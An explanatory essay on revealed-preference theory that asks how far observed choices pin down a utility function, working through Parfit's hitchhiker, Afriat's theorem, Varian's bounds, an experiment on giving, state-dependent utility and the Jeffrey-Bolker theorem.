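# Whether choices reveal a unique utility function, and what it costs to add terminal values

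## What does it mean to read a utility function from choices?

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that an agent chooses the option with the highest number, or with the highest expected number when chance is involved. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to describe what an agent wants. Choices are easier to observe than wants, so revealed-preference theory, a branch of economics that dates from 1938, infers what people prefer from what they choose. But a choice also depends on what the agent believes and how the agent decides, so two people with different wants can make the same choice.

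### The hitchhiker who pays

A traveller is dying in a desert. A driver who can perfectly predict what people will do comes past, and will take the traveller to town only if the traveller is going to pay one cent once safe. The two do not speak. The driver predicts that the traveller will pay and takes the traveller to town, and the traveller recovers and pays the cent.

The blogger SilasBarta (2010) told roughly this story in *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, with a superbeing named Omega as the driver. He deliberately set the price absurdly low so that readers would apply their ordinary intuitions about paying. By the time the traveller pays, he has already been rescued, and paying brings him no benefit.

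The story goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagined that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert and that he offers the only other driver a great reward, payable at his home. He cannot lie convincingly, and he knows that he never does what will be worse for himself. So he knows that he would break his promise once he was home, the other driver can see it too, and he spends the night in the desert. Parfit wanted to show that a person who never acts against his own interest can be worse off for it. His traveller never gets as far as paying. SilasBarta's traveller does pay, and an onlooker may wonder why. There are at least five answers:

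- He likes the driver and is glad for the driver to have the cent.
- He dislikes breaking promises, and regards the rescue as a bargain although nobody said a word.
- He fears that the driver will punish him if he keeps the money.
- He cares only about himself, but he decides by a rule that takes the driver's prediction into account, since people who would refuse to pay never leave the desert.
- He made a mistake. He meant to keep the cent and pressed the wrong button at the bank.

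In a comment on SilasBarta's post, Perplexed preferred a more realistic story, with a spoken promise and a driver who is merely good at reading faces. Perplexed held that the traveller pays because he would find breaking his word more unpleasant than losing the money. SilasBarta replied that the payment fits a traveller who likes Omega equally as well as one who does not and pays for his own benefit. He concluded that the traveller's actions do not reveal a unique utility function.

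### The basic terms

Stating that conclusion exactly requires three terms. An outcome is a way things may turn out, described in all the detail the agent cares about. For example, the traveller is alive in town and one cent poorer, and the driver is one cent richer. A choice is the option an agent takes when others are available, such as paying the driver when the traveller could have kept the cent. The agent's counterpart is the other party whose gains or losses depend on the choice, in this case the driver.

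The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines preferring one option to another as taking it to be more desirable or more worthy of choice. Many economists treat a preference as nothing more than a pattern in choices, a view most philosophers reject. A utility function represents a ranking of options with numbers. If someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, the function might assign 1 to Cardiff and 0.75 to Bangkok.

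A belief is what the agent takes to be true or probable, such as the traveller's belief that the driver will come after him for the money. A decision rule is the procedure that turns beliefs and utilities into a choice. The standard rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability given that action. Some rules compare policies instead of single actions. A policy specifies what the agent does in each situation, such as "pay if rescued, and otherwise keep the money".

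The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the standard rule in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) with a man whose sister has pneumonia. The man assigns a utility of 1 to her living and 0 to her dying. He believes she has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it. The expected utility is therefore 0.9 if he gives her the drug and 0.3 if he doesn't, so he gives it to her.

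The same example shows the difference between instrumental and terminal values. The man wants to give his sister penicillin only because he expects it to cure her, and if he expected it to kill her, he would fight to keep it away from her. Penicillin is therefore an instrumental value, wanted as a means to her survival, which is a terminal value because he wants it for its own sake. Only the terminal value appears in his utility function. The instrumental value comes from his beliefs about what penicillin does and disappears if those beliefs change.

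These terms make the five readings of the payment easier to distinguish. If we measure everything in cents, the traveller's own loss from paying is 1.

| Reading | What his utility function counts | What he believes | How he decides | Paying comes out best if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the driver | His own money, plus the driver's money times a weight *k* | The driver will get the cent | Compares the two actions now | *k* > 1 |
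| Dislikes breaking promises | His own money, minus a penalty *c* for a broken promise | He is under a promise | Compares the two actions now | *c* > 1 |
| Fears punishment | His own money, minus the harm *s* of a punishment | Refusing brings punishment with probability *p* | Compares the two actions now | *p* × *s* > 1 |
| Cares only for himself, counts the prediction | His own money, plus his life, worth *V* | The driver predicts correctly | Compares the policies of paying and refusing | *V* > 1 |
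| Made a mistake | His own money | Paying brings him nothing | Compares the two actions now, then slips | Never, but he pays anyway |

Most of these conditions are very easy to meet, partly because the price is tiny. The fourth row even allows a traveller who dislikes the driver and counts each cent the driver gains as half a cent lost to himself. For him, the policy of paying counts as a loss of 1.5 instead of 1. He values his life far more than that, so he still pays. Someone watching the bank transfer could not tell him from a traveller who is fond of the driver.

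### One utility function or many

A utility function rationalises a set of choices if every choice in the set was a best choice according to that function. The five readings show that several functions can rationalise one payment, but one payment is very little evidence. Perplexed made this point against SilasBarta, and proposed comparing travellers who made an explicit promise with travellers who made none. Perplexed argued that the difference in what the two groups pay is due to the promise, and the rest is due to liking. More choices can rule out readings that fit a single choice.

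Choices uniquely determine a utility function if only one function fits all the choices an agent would make in every possible situation, including situations that never occur. The utility function is then identified. If those choices rule out some candidates but leave more than one, it is partly identified.

*Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) points out that a utility function giving every option the same number rationalises any purchases, because every option ties for best. To learn anything from choices, an observer therefore has to assume something about the function in advance. Studies of consumers usually assume that more is better, which makes some records of purchases impossible to rationalise. Suppose a shopper buys basket A on a day when basket B is cheaper. She could have bought B and something extra, so A must have higher utility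 than B. If on another day she buys B when A costs no more, B must have at least as much utility as A, and no function can satisfy both conditions.

Even with sensible restrictions, more than one utility function will always fit a person's choices, but much of this multiplicity is harmless. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. You are indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have 3/4. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must have 4. The second set of numbers is the first multiplied by 4, plus 1. The two sets differ in their zero and unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, but they describe the same preferences and lead to the same choice between any two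 lotteries over the three cities.

If the agent never faces a lottery, its choices constrain the numbers even less. Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I*, noted that one could number a person's successively better positions 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, and that nothing in the person's behaviour would favour either series, because only the order matters. Under risk, however, different numberings can predict different choices. If one lottery gives an even chance of utilities 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of 0 and 5, the averages are 3 and 2.5, so the agent should choose the first. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the four prizes in the same order but makes the averages 3 and 5, so the agent should choose the second. An observer who can offer lotteries can therefore discover which numbering is right, up to the choice of zero and unit.

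The choice of zero and unit matters only for comparing people. Two travellers might rank every holiday and every lottery identically, even though one loves Cardiff and the other finds it merely the least bad option. Nobody could tell from their choices which of them gains more from the trip. To describe what a single agent wants, any convenient zero and unit will do.

Multiplicity is harmful when the rival functions fit the same choices but disagree about what the agent wants. In the worst case, they give the agent opposite attitudes toward the counterpart. The hitchhiker who likes the driver has a positive weight on the driver's money, and the one who dislikes him has a negative weight. A change of units can't turn one function into the other, because it multiplies every weight by the same positive number and so preserves its sign. If the driver later falls on hard times, with no rescue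 or prediction involved, the friendly hitchhiker may send money, while the hostile one will be pleased. Whether the observer can count on such occasions to tell the two apart depends on how much he already knows about the hitchhikers' beliefs and decision rules.

### Where the project came from

Nineteenth-century economists such as Alfred Marshall and Léon Walras treated utility as a quantity that could be measured given enough facts. Vilfredo Pareto abandoned this assumption in the early twentieth century, and Hicks and Allen set out to rebuild the theory of value without measurable utility. They replaced the extra utility from one more unit of a good with a rate of exchange, which is how much of another good would just compensate a person for losing that unit.

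In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), Paul Samuelson applied the same criticism to the replacement. If economists cannot know by introspection how utility behaves, he argued, many will doubt that they can know how these rates of exchange behave either. He wrote that even the most modern theory showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". His alternative started from purchases. If a consumer buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the basket she bought. Samuelson's condition was that a consumer who reveals a preference for one basket over another should not reveal the opposite preference on some other occasion. This is now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, 2019).

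In *Not a behaviorist*, Moscati (2019) examined Samuelson's writings as a doctoral student between 1936 and 1940. He found that from about the middle of 1938 Samuelson advocated ordinal utility, in which only the order of the numbers matters. The young Samuelson is usually described as a behaviourist who wanted to remove utility from economics altogether, which Moscati found misleading.

Later work brought utility functions back in. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the weak axiom to rule out longer cycles, such as when a consumer reveals a preference for A over B, for B over C, and then for C over A. Samuelson and Houthakker had both assumed that the economist can see what a consumer would buy at every possible price. Sydney Afriat dropped that assumption in 1967. He showed that if a finite list of purchases is free of the relevant cycles, some well-behaved utility function rationalises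 the whole list, and his method lets an economist construct one from the prices and quantities. The theorem does not guarantee that only one such function exists.

How much this matters depends on what the function is for. In his 1970 Nobel lecture, Samuelson compared the economist's practice with that of physicists, who find it useful to describe a ball rolling down a slope as if it were minimising a certain integral. The description helps them predict, and nobody supposes that the ball wants anything. An economist who only wants to forecast next month's purchases can likewise use whichever utility function forecasts well. But forecasting well is not enough for someone who wants to know whether the hitchhiker likes the driver.

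## How much do choices fix when beliefs are known and the agent makes no mistakes?

An agent's preferences are easiest to infer from choices when the observer knows the agent's beliefs and the agent always chooses a best available option. A shopper with a fixed income comes close to this case. She knows the prices and what is in each basket, and the observer can read her receipts.

### The axioms

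Suppose she buys only rice and beans, and write (4, 1) for 4 kilos of rice and 1 kilo of beans. Prices of (1, 2) mean 1 coin for a kilo of rice and 2 coins for a kilo of beans. On each shopping trip *t* the observer records the prices *p*ₜ and the basket *x*ₜ. The cost of any basket *x* at those prices, written *p*ₜ·*x*, is the price of each good times its quantity, added up. Economists then define two relations between baskets:

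- *x*ₜ R *x*ₛ (*x*ₜ is revealed preferred to *x*ₛ) if *p*ₜ·*x*ₜ ≥ *p*ₜ·*x*ₛ. She bought *x*ₜ when she could have afforded *x*ₛ.
- *x*ₜ P *x*ₛ (*x*ₜ is strictly revealed preferred to *x*ₛ) if *p*ₜ·*x*ₜ > *p*ₜ·*x*ₛ. She could have bought *x*ₛ and kept some change.

The weak axiom of revealed preference forbids any pair of different baskets with both *x*ₜ R *x*ₛ and *x*ₛ R *x*ₜ. The generalised axiom, which Varian (1982) introduced in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, forbids any chain *x*₁ R *x*₂ R … R *x*ₙ that closes with *x*ₙ P *x*₁. Unlike the weak axiom, it covers chains of any length and allows ties, so a shopper who likes two equally expensive baskets equally may buy one today and the other tomorrow.

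The following purchases violate both. At prices (1, 2) the shopper buys (1, 2.5) for 6 coins, when (2.5, 1) would have cost 4.5. At prices (2, 1) she buys (2.5, 1) for 6 coins, when (1, 2.5) would have cost 4.5. As with the shopper who switched between baskets A and B, each basket would need a higher utility than the other, so no utility function on which more is better fits both purchases.

With two goods, checking every pair of trips is enough. Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano (2019), in *The Theory of Weak Revealed Preference*, trace this result to Rose in 1958 and, for the version that allows ties, to Banerjee and Murphy in 2006. With three goods a shopper can pass every pairwise check and still go round in a circle. Suppose she has 2 coins on each trip and buys as follows:

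| Trip | Price of rice | Price of beans | Price of lentils | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 kilo of rice |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 kilo of beans |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 kilo of lentils |

The shopper reveals a strict preference for rice over beans, for beans over lentils, and for lentils over rice. No two trips contradict each other, because whenever she chose a kilo of one food over a cheaper kilo of another, she could not have afforded the first food on the trip when she bought the second. But the three trips together break the generalised axiom. Aguiar and colleagues show that one can still describe such a shopper as having many utility functions, one for each pair of buying situations, but no single function fits all her choices.

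The strict relation P relies on the agent having some use for the money left over when she buys the cheaper option. Dziewulski and colleagues give an example with goods that come only in whole units. A buyer takes one unit of the first good at prices (3, 2) and one unit of the second at prices (2, 3), paying 3 each time when the other good cost 2. These choices violate the generalised axiom. Yet a buyer who wants as many items as possible might well make them, because the leftover coin would not have bought anything. If the buyer could have spent that coin on a divisible good, the choices would be contradictory again.

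### Afriat's theorem

Stated in full, Afriat's theorem is that three conditions are equivalent for any finite list of purchases:

1. The list satisfies the generalised axiom.
2. There are numbers *u*ₜ and positive multipliers *λ*ₜ, one of each for every trip, such that *u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + *λ*ₜ *p*ₜ·(*x*ₛ − *x*ₜ) for every pair of trips *s* and *t*.
3. Some continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function rationalises the list.

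In the second condition, *u*ₜ is the utility of the basket bought on trip *t*, and *λ*ₜ is the utility one more coin would have given her on that trip. The term *p*ₜ·(*x*ₛ − *x*ₜ) is how many more coins the other basket would have cost. So a basket that was 3 coins too expensive can be better than the one she bought, but by no more than 3 coins' worth of utility.

Given numbers that satisfy these inequalities, Afriat's method builds a utility function directly:

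*U*(*x*) = the smallest, over all trips *t*, of *u*ₜ + *λ*ₜ *p*ₜ·(*x* − *x*ₜ)

We can define a basket's utility as the lowest of its valuations, one from each trip. The valuation from trip *t* starts at *u*ₜ, the utility of the basket *x*ₜ she bought, and adds *λ*ₜ for every coin more than *x*ₜ the new basket would have cost on that trip, or subtracts *λ*ₜ for every coin less. Any basket she could have afforded on trip *t* cost no more than *x*ₜ, so its valuation from that trip is at most *u*ₜ, and its utility can't be higher. The inequalities guarantee that *x*ₜ itself gets exactly *u*ₜ, so what she bought was a best choice on every trip.

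A concave function rates a mixture of two baskets at least as highly as the average of their separate ratings. If some increasing utility function fits a finite list of receipts, a concave one does too, so no such list could show that the shopper's utility is not concave. Concavity is an assumption the economist adds. In *Revealed Convex Preference*, Quah and Tang (2026) identify settings in which the corresponding assumption about preferences, convexity, can't be tested even with infinitely many observations.

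*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes testing language models against finite-data axioms of this kind. The test gives a model made-up budgets and measures how far its choices depart from the axioms, without specifying a utility function. Andrews stresses that a model could pass even if its choices fit a terrible utility function, and that many different functions may fit the same responses.

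### Two purchases that fit opposite rankings

Now suppose the shopper has 6 coins per trip. At prices (1, 2) she buys (4, 1), and at prices (2, 1) she buys (1, 4). On each trip, her basket costs all 6 coins and the other would have cost 9. She could never have afforded the basket she didn't buy, so the generalised axiom holds trivially.

Set both multipliers to 1. Afriat's inequalities become *u*₂ ≤ *u*₁ + 3 and *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ + 3, which allow any difference between the two utilities from −3 to 3. If we let *u*₁ be 0 and call the other utility *d*, the utility of *r* kilos of rice and *b* kilos of beans is

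*U*(*r*, *b*) = the smaller of *r* + 2*b* − 6 and *d* + 2*r* + *b* − 6

With *d* = 2, (1, 4) has a utility of 2 and (4, 1) has a utility of 0, so she prefers (1, 4). With *d* = −2, the utility of (1, 4) is −2 and that of (4, 1) is still 0, so she prefers (4, 1). Both functions rationalise both receipts. Unlike a change of zero and unit, switching between them reverses a preference and changes what she will do next. If rice and beans both cost 1 coin and she has 5 coins, she will buy (1.5, 3.5) under the first function and (3.5, 1.5) under the second.

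A third receipt can settle the ranking even if she never chooses between the two baskets directly. Suppose that at prices (2, 3) she spends 12 coins on (1.5, 3). She could have bought (4, 1) for 11, so she prefers (1.5, 3) to (4, 1). When she bought (1, 4), she could have spent the 6 coins she had on (1.5, 3) instead, so she likes (1, 4) at least as much as (1.5, 3). Every increasing utility function that fits the three receipts therefore ranks (1, 4) above (4, 1).

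### Varian's bounds

Varian made this sort of reasoning systematic. His method finds what all the well-behaved utility functions that fit the choices have in common, rather than picking one of them. *Empirical Revealed Preference* (Crawford and De Rock, 2013) explains that for any basket, whether or not the shopper has ever bought it, some baskets must be at least as good and others must be no better. The baskets she likes exactly as much, called an indifference curve, must lie between these two groups.

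Returning to the two original receipts, we can ask how many beans she would need with one kilo of rice to be as well off as with the basket (2, 2), which she has never bought.

Four kilos are certainly enough. On the second trip she could have bought (2, 2) for 6 coins, and she took (1, 4).

Finding the lower limit takes another step. If her utility function is concave, there are some prices at which she would buy (2, 2). Beans can't cost more than twice as much as rice at those prices, because (4, 1) would then be cheaper than (2, 2), and she has already bought (4, 1) when (2, 2) cost the same. So giving up a kilo of rice saves her at least the price of half a kilo of beans. A kilo of rice with less than 2.5 kilos of beans would therefore be cheaper than (2, 2) at those prices, and since she would still buy (2, 2), the cheaper bundle must be worse.

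The two receipts can only narrow the answer to between 2.5 and 4 kilos. Afriat's function gives 2.5 with *d* = 3 and 4 with *d* = 0. Forecasts are also limited to a range. If both goods cost 1 coin and she spends 5 coins, she will buy between 1 and 4 kilos of rice, since buying less or more than that would contradict one of the earlier receipts.

Crawford and De Rock acknowledge the criticism that such bounds can be too wide to be very useful. More observations usually tighten them, and in the limit, when the observer sees purchases at a dense set of prices, the indifference curves are unique.

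### When the observer sees every choice

A 1978 theorem by Mas-Colell covers this limit. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) restates it, only one preference ordering remains as purchases accumulate, provided that the utility function is Lipschitz continuous, meaning it can rise or fall only so steeply. Some condition of this sort matters because, as *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows, a utility function can be identified in the usual sense without being recoverable from a finite experiment. That paper's positive results are for choices involving money, where it is clear which outcomes count as more.

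Even a complete ranking of baskets fixes only the order of their utilities, as Hicks and Allen noted. Two functions *u* and *v* represent the same ranking exactly when there is an increasing function *f* such that *v*(*x*) = *f*(*u*(*x*)) for every basket *x*. Economists therefore say that utility under certainty is unique up to an increasing transformation. The sizes of the gaps between utilities mean nothing, because *f* can stretch one gap and shrink another. But the choice of *f* doesn't affect the rate at which she would trade rice for beans, since that rate depends only on which baskets she likes equally.

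Lotteries pin down more. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered an agent who chooses between lotteries with known probabilities and meets four conditions:

- She can compare any two lotteries.
- Her preferences do not go round in circles.
- If she prefers A to B and B to C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, doesn't change which she prefers.

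Such an agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some function *u*, and the only other functions that give the same ranking are those of the form *au* + *b*, with *a* positive. The holiday example shows why. Once we assign utilities to Amsterdam and Cardiff, the lottery between them that is exactly as good as Bangkok determines Bangkok's utility.

Ratios of differences in utility are now meaningful, because subtracting cancels *b* and dividing cancels *a*. On both scales in that example, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. Ratios of the utilities themselves are still not meaningful, because they depend on the scale. Cardiff's utility is a third higher than Bangkok's on one scale (1 against 0.75) and a quarter higher on the other (5 against 4).

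| Statement | Complete ranking, no lotteries | All choices between lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| She prefers A to B | Meaningful | Meaningful |
| She would give up 2 kilos of rice for 1 of beans | Meaningful | Meaningful |
| The step from C to B is bigger for her than the step from B to A | Meaningless | Meaningful |
| A has twice the utility of B for her | Meaningless | Meaningless |
| A has more utility for her than for her neighbour | Meaningless | Meaningless |

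### Liking and disliking a counterpart

This remaining freedom does not affect whether an agent likes or dislikes a counterpart. Instead of rice and beans, she could be dividing coins between herself and somebody else, with a choice between (5, 5) and (5, 2), where her own coins come first. Afriat's reasoning still applies, although these options are not baskets on a budget. Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2016) extended it in *A Comprehensive Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* to any set of options, as long as the observer can say in advance that some are better than others. Here the observer need only assume that she wants more coins for herself when the other person's share stays the same.

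If she takes (5, 5) over (5, 2), any utility function that rationalises the choice gives (5, 5) at least as much utility. Someone who disliked the other person's gains would rank (5, 2) higher, and no increasing transformation can reverse that order, so her choice rules out dislike, at least over this range. It doesn't show that she likes those gains, because someone who didn't care about them would be indifferent and might take either option. Nishimura and colleagues distinguish rationalising a choice, which allows the rejected options to tie with it, from strictly rationalising it, which requires them to be worse. Taking (5, 5) would show liking only if the function has to strictly rationalise the choice.

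An observer can also rule out indifference by offering choices in which generosity costs the agent coins. Suppose she takes (4, 5) over (5, 2). She would like (5, 5) even more than (4, 5), so she must rank (5, 5) strictly above (5, 2), which differs only in giving the other person three fewer coins. If her utility is her own coins plus *k* times the other person's coins, then 4 + 5*k* is at least 5 + 2*k*, so *k* is at least 1/3. If she also takes (5, 2) over (3, 5), *k* is at most 2/3. More offers would narrow the range.

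All of this depends on the observer knowing that she expects nothing to follow from her choice except the coins.

### An experiment on giving

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, applied the axioms to generosity (GARP is short for the generalised axiom of revealed preference). They recruited 176 volunteers from economics courses and asked each to divide tokens with an anonymous partner. In a typical task, the participant divided 60 tokens, each worth 1 point to the participant if kept or 2 points to the partner if given away. A point was worth 10 cents. Andreoni and Miller changed the number of tokens and their values from task to task to vary both the participant's income and the price of giving. Giving the partner one point cost the participant between a quarter of a point and four points. Most participants faced eight such budgets, and those in the last session faced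 eleven. The experimenters then picked one of each participant's decisions at random and carried it out.

Eighteen participants broke at least one of the revealed-preference axioms, but most of these violations were tiny. Andreoni and Miller measured them with an index of how far a person's budgets would have to shrink before the contradictions disappeared. Fourteen of the 18 needed only an infinitesimal change. Three scored below 0.95, a threshold adopted from Varian, and Andreoni and Miller counted only those three as inconsistent when they reported that over 98% of participants were consistent. If every violation counts, about 90% were consistent.

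The high pass rate is meaningful because the test is hard to pass by chance. When the researchers simulated participants who chose at random, 78% of them broke the axioms on the eight budgets, and 95% on the eleven. The real participants were far more consistent than the simulated ones.

For 76 of the 176, or 43%, a simple utility function fitted exactly. There were three types:

- Forty were perfectly selfish and kept everything. Their utility is just their own payoff.
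- Twenty-five always made the two payoffs equal. Their utility is the smaller of the two.
- Eleven gave each token to whoever would get more points from it. Their utility is the sum of the two payoffs.

After assigning everyone else to the nearest type, Andreoni and Miller classified 47% of all participants as selfish or nearly so, 30% as equalisers and 22% as maximisers of the total. The last two groups showed concern for their partners in the sense above, since they gave up money to raise their partners' payoffs.

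The selfish group's choices reveal less about what they want. They kept every token even when it would have been worth at least three times as much to the partner. So the weight *k* is at most 1/3, which is true of both an indifferent person and a spiteful one. Telling them apart requires a choice in which both people gain or lose together.

In their last session, Andreoni and Miller fixed how many tokens each person would get and let the participant set the value of every token between 0 and 10 cents. With 10 tokens for the participant and 130 for the partner, a value of 10 cents gave the participant $1 and the partner $13. Choosing 6 cents would cut these amounts to $0.60 and $7.80. A person who wants more money for herself would choose the lower value only if she preferred the partner to have less.

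Eight of the 34 participants in this session cut the value at least once, but only one cut it to zero. Of the 21 cuts, 15 came in the two tasks that left the participant behind the partner, and 4 in the two that put the participant ahead. The observer can't summarise these people's attitude to the partner with one positive or negative weight. One participant's choices fitted a utility function that assigns lower utility to large gaps in either direction. Four of the eight made choices that no convex preferences could explain.

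The fitted functions also predicted behavior fairly well in an earlier study of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. They predicted cooperation between 6% and 22% of the time, and players had cooperated 20% of the time. The functions did worse for two studies with a "double blind" procedure, which keeps even the experimenters from knowing who gave what. People in those studies gave only 9% and 15%. Participants in the original experiment gave away 23% on average when one point for the partner cost them one point, much as in other ordinary experiments. Andreoni and Miller concluded that people probably care about more than the final division of the money. If some participants gave partly because the experimenter would see, an observer who recorded only the two payoffs would overestimate how much they cared about their partners.

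## Can one choice show liking under one belief and dislike under another?

Andreoni and Miller told their participants exactly what each token was worth to the partner. In ordinary life, people often don't know whether a gift will do any good, so a friend who expects it to help and an enemy who expects it to hurt may send the same gift.

### The sealed bottle

Ann can pay 1 coin to send Ben a sealed bottle of wine. If the wine is sound, the bottle is worth 10 coins to Ben. If it is spoiled, it will make him ill, which is as bad for him as losing 10 coins. Ann's utility is her own coins plus *a* times Ben's payoff, where *a* is negative if she dislikes him. She thinks the wine is sound with probability *p*. Ben's expected payoff is therefore 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 10, and Ann's expected gain before the cost is

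*a*(20*p* − 10)

If *a* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.9, Ann expects Ben to gain 8 on average, which is worth 4 to her, so she pays. If *a* is −0.5 and *p* is 0.1, she expects him to lose 8 on average, which is also worth 4 to her, so she pays in that case too. Raising the price doesn't help an observer tell whether Ann likes or dislikes Ben, because she will pay up to 4 coins in both cases.

The same is true for any *a* and *p*. Replacing *a* with −*a* and *p* with 1 − *p* reverses the sign of both factors, so their product stays the same. Nor does the price reveal how strongly Ann feels. All of the following fit a highest price of 4 coins:

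| Ann's probability that the wine is sound | Ben's expected payoff | Her weight on his payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.3 | −4 | −1 |
| 0.1 | −8 | −0.5 |
| 0 | −10 | −0.4 |

The observer does learn that Ann isn't indifferent to Ben, that her weight is either at least 0.4 or at most −0.4, and that she doesn't think the two possibilities are equally likely.

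The ambiguity remains even when the gain and the loss are unequal. If Ben lost 30 instead of 10 from spoiled wine, a price of 4 would fit either a friend with *p* = 0.9 and a weight of 2/3 or an enemy with *p* = 0.1 and a weight of −2/13.

### State-dependent utility

Economists have mostly studied a one-person version of this problem. They use the word "states" for the possibilities an agent is uncertain about, in this case "sound" and "spoiled". Utility is state-dependent if the same prize is worth more to the agent in one state than in another.

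Suppose Ann thinks the wine is equally likely to be sound or spoiled. If it is spoiled, she will have to pay Ben's doctor, and a coin will be worth 3 to her instead of 1. A coin that she receives only if the wine is sound adds 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 to her expected utility, and a coin that she receives only if it is spoiled adds 1/2 × 3 = 3/2. Another woman gives the two states probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4 and values a coin at 2 in both. For her, the same two coins add 1/4 × 2 = 1/2 and 3/4 × 2 = 3/2, so she and Ann will accept and refuse the same bets.

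In general, if an option *f* gives the agent *f*(*s*) in state *s*, its expected utility is the sum over all states of *p*(*s*) × *u*ₛ(*f*(*s*)). For any other probabilities *q*(*s*), as long as none is zero,

*p*(*s*) × *u*ₛ(*f*(*s*)) = *q*(*s*) × [*p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*)] × *u*ₛ(*f*(*s*))

So an agent with probabilities *q* and utilities multiplied by *p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*) makes the same choices as one with probabilities *p* and the original utilities. The choices depend only on the product of probability and utility scale in each state. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) points out that an observer therefore can't tell which probabilities and utilities the agent has, even when one of the utility functions that fit the choices is the same in both states. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) notes that a high value may come from a high perceived likelihood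 or a high utility.

The factor *p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*) is always positive, so this kind of rescaling can't turn liking into disliking within a state. The bottle hides Ann's attitude because it combines a gain for Ben in one state with a loss for him in the other.

### Aumann's letter to Savage

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage gave conditions under which an agent's choices fit expected utility with what seems to be a single set of probabilities. Robert Aumann objected in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, which Jacques Drèze printed in 1987. In Aumann's example, a man's wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. Someone could offer him bets on the outcome to learn how he rates her chances, but money may not mean the same to him if she dies.

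In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) considers four ways the husband might react. In each, *x* dollars are worth *x* to him if his wife lives.

| Reaction if she dies | Utility of *x* dollars if she dies | His probability that she dies | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes cautious | √*x* | 1/2 | Which event looks likelier depends on the size of the prize |
| Renounces money | −*x* | 1/3 | Her death looks less likely than something impossible |
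| Stops caring about anything | The same for every *x* | 1/2 | Her death has probability 0 |
| Enjoys everything half as much | *x*/2 | 1/2 | Her death has probability 1/3 |

The first two husbands violate Savage's conditions, so an observer who sees enough of their bets can at least tell that something is wrong. The husband who renounces money is the closest to Ann's case, since he switches between liking and disliking a dollar, and this shows in his bets. The last two satisfy every condition, but Savage's method assigns them probabilities they do not hold.

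Savage replied that the prizes needed a fuller description. For the husband, "$50 and the operation has succeeded" and "$50 and the operation has failed" are different prizes, and each can have its own fixed utility. Baccelli objects that Savage's theory would then require the husband to rank impossible options, such as one that gives him "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation fails. Describing prizes this way would also rule out state-dependent utility by definition, although economists who study insurance routinely assume that the value of money to people depends on their health. Savage admitted that the problem was serious but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along" (quoted in Tsakas, 2023, *Belief identification by proxy*).

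Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) that the problem can arise without grief or illness. In a simplified version of their example, a dollar will be worth either one euro or half a euro tomorrow. An investor is indifferent between a dollar paid only in the first case and a dollar paid only in the second. If we assume that a dollar is equally valuable to her in both cases, she must think them equally likely. But her indifference also holds between one euro in the first case and half a euro in the second, since these are the same payments. If we assume that a euro is equally valuable to her in both cases, she must think the second case twice as likely as the first, with a probability of 2/3. Her choices are the same in either currency, so we can't use them to decide which currency is the measure of value.

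### Jeffrey and Bolker's theorem

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) has the agent rank propositions rather than bets. She ranks them, including propositions about her own acts, by how much she would welcome learning that they were true. Jeffrey called the corresponding number a proposition's desirability, written des. If two propositions can't both be true, the desirability of "X or Y" is the average of des(X) and des(Y), weighted by their probabilities.

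The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that suitable probabilities and desirabilities exist if the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous and meets three further conditions:

- Any proposition she doesn't rule out can be split into smaller possibilities without end.
- "X or Y" always ranks between X and Y when they can't both be true.
- Her ranking yields consistent comparisons of probability, whichever propositions an observer uses to make them.

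Even a complete ranking of this kind does not determine the numbers uniquely. If P and des fit it, another pair P′ and des′ fits it exactly when there are constants *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* such that

des′(X) = (*A* des(X) + *B*) / (*C* des(X) + *D*)

P′(X) = P(X) × (*C* des(X) + *D*)

The constants must satisfy *AD* − *BC* > 0, and *C* des(X) + *D* must be positive for every proposition X and equal to 1 when X is certainly true.

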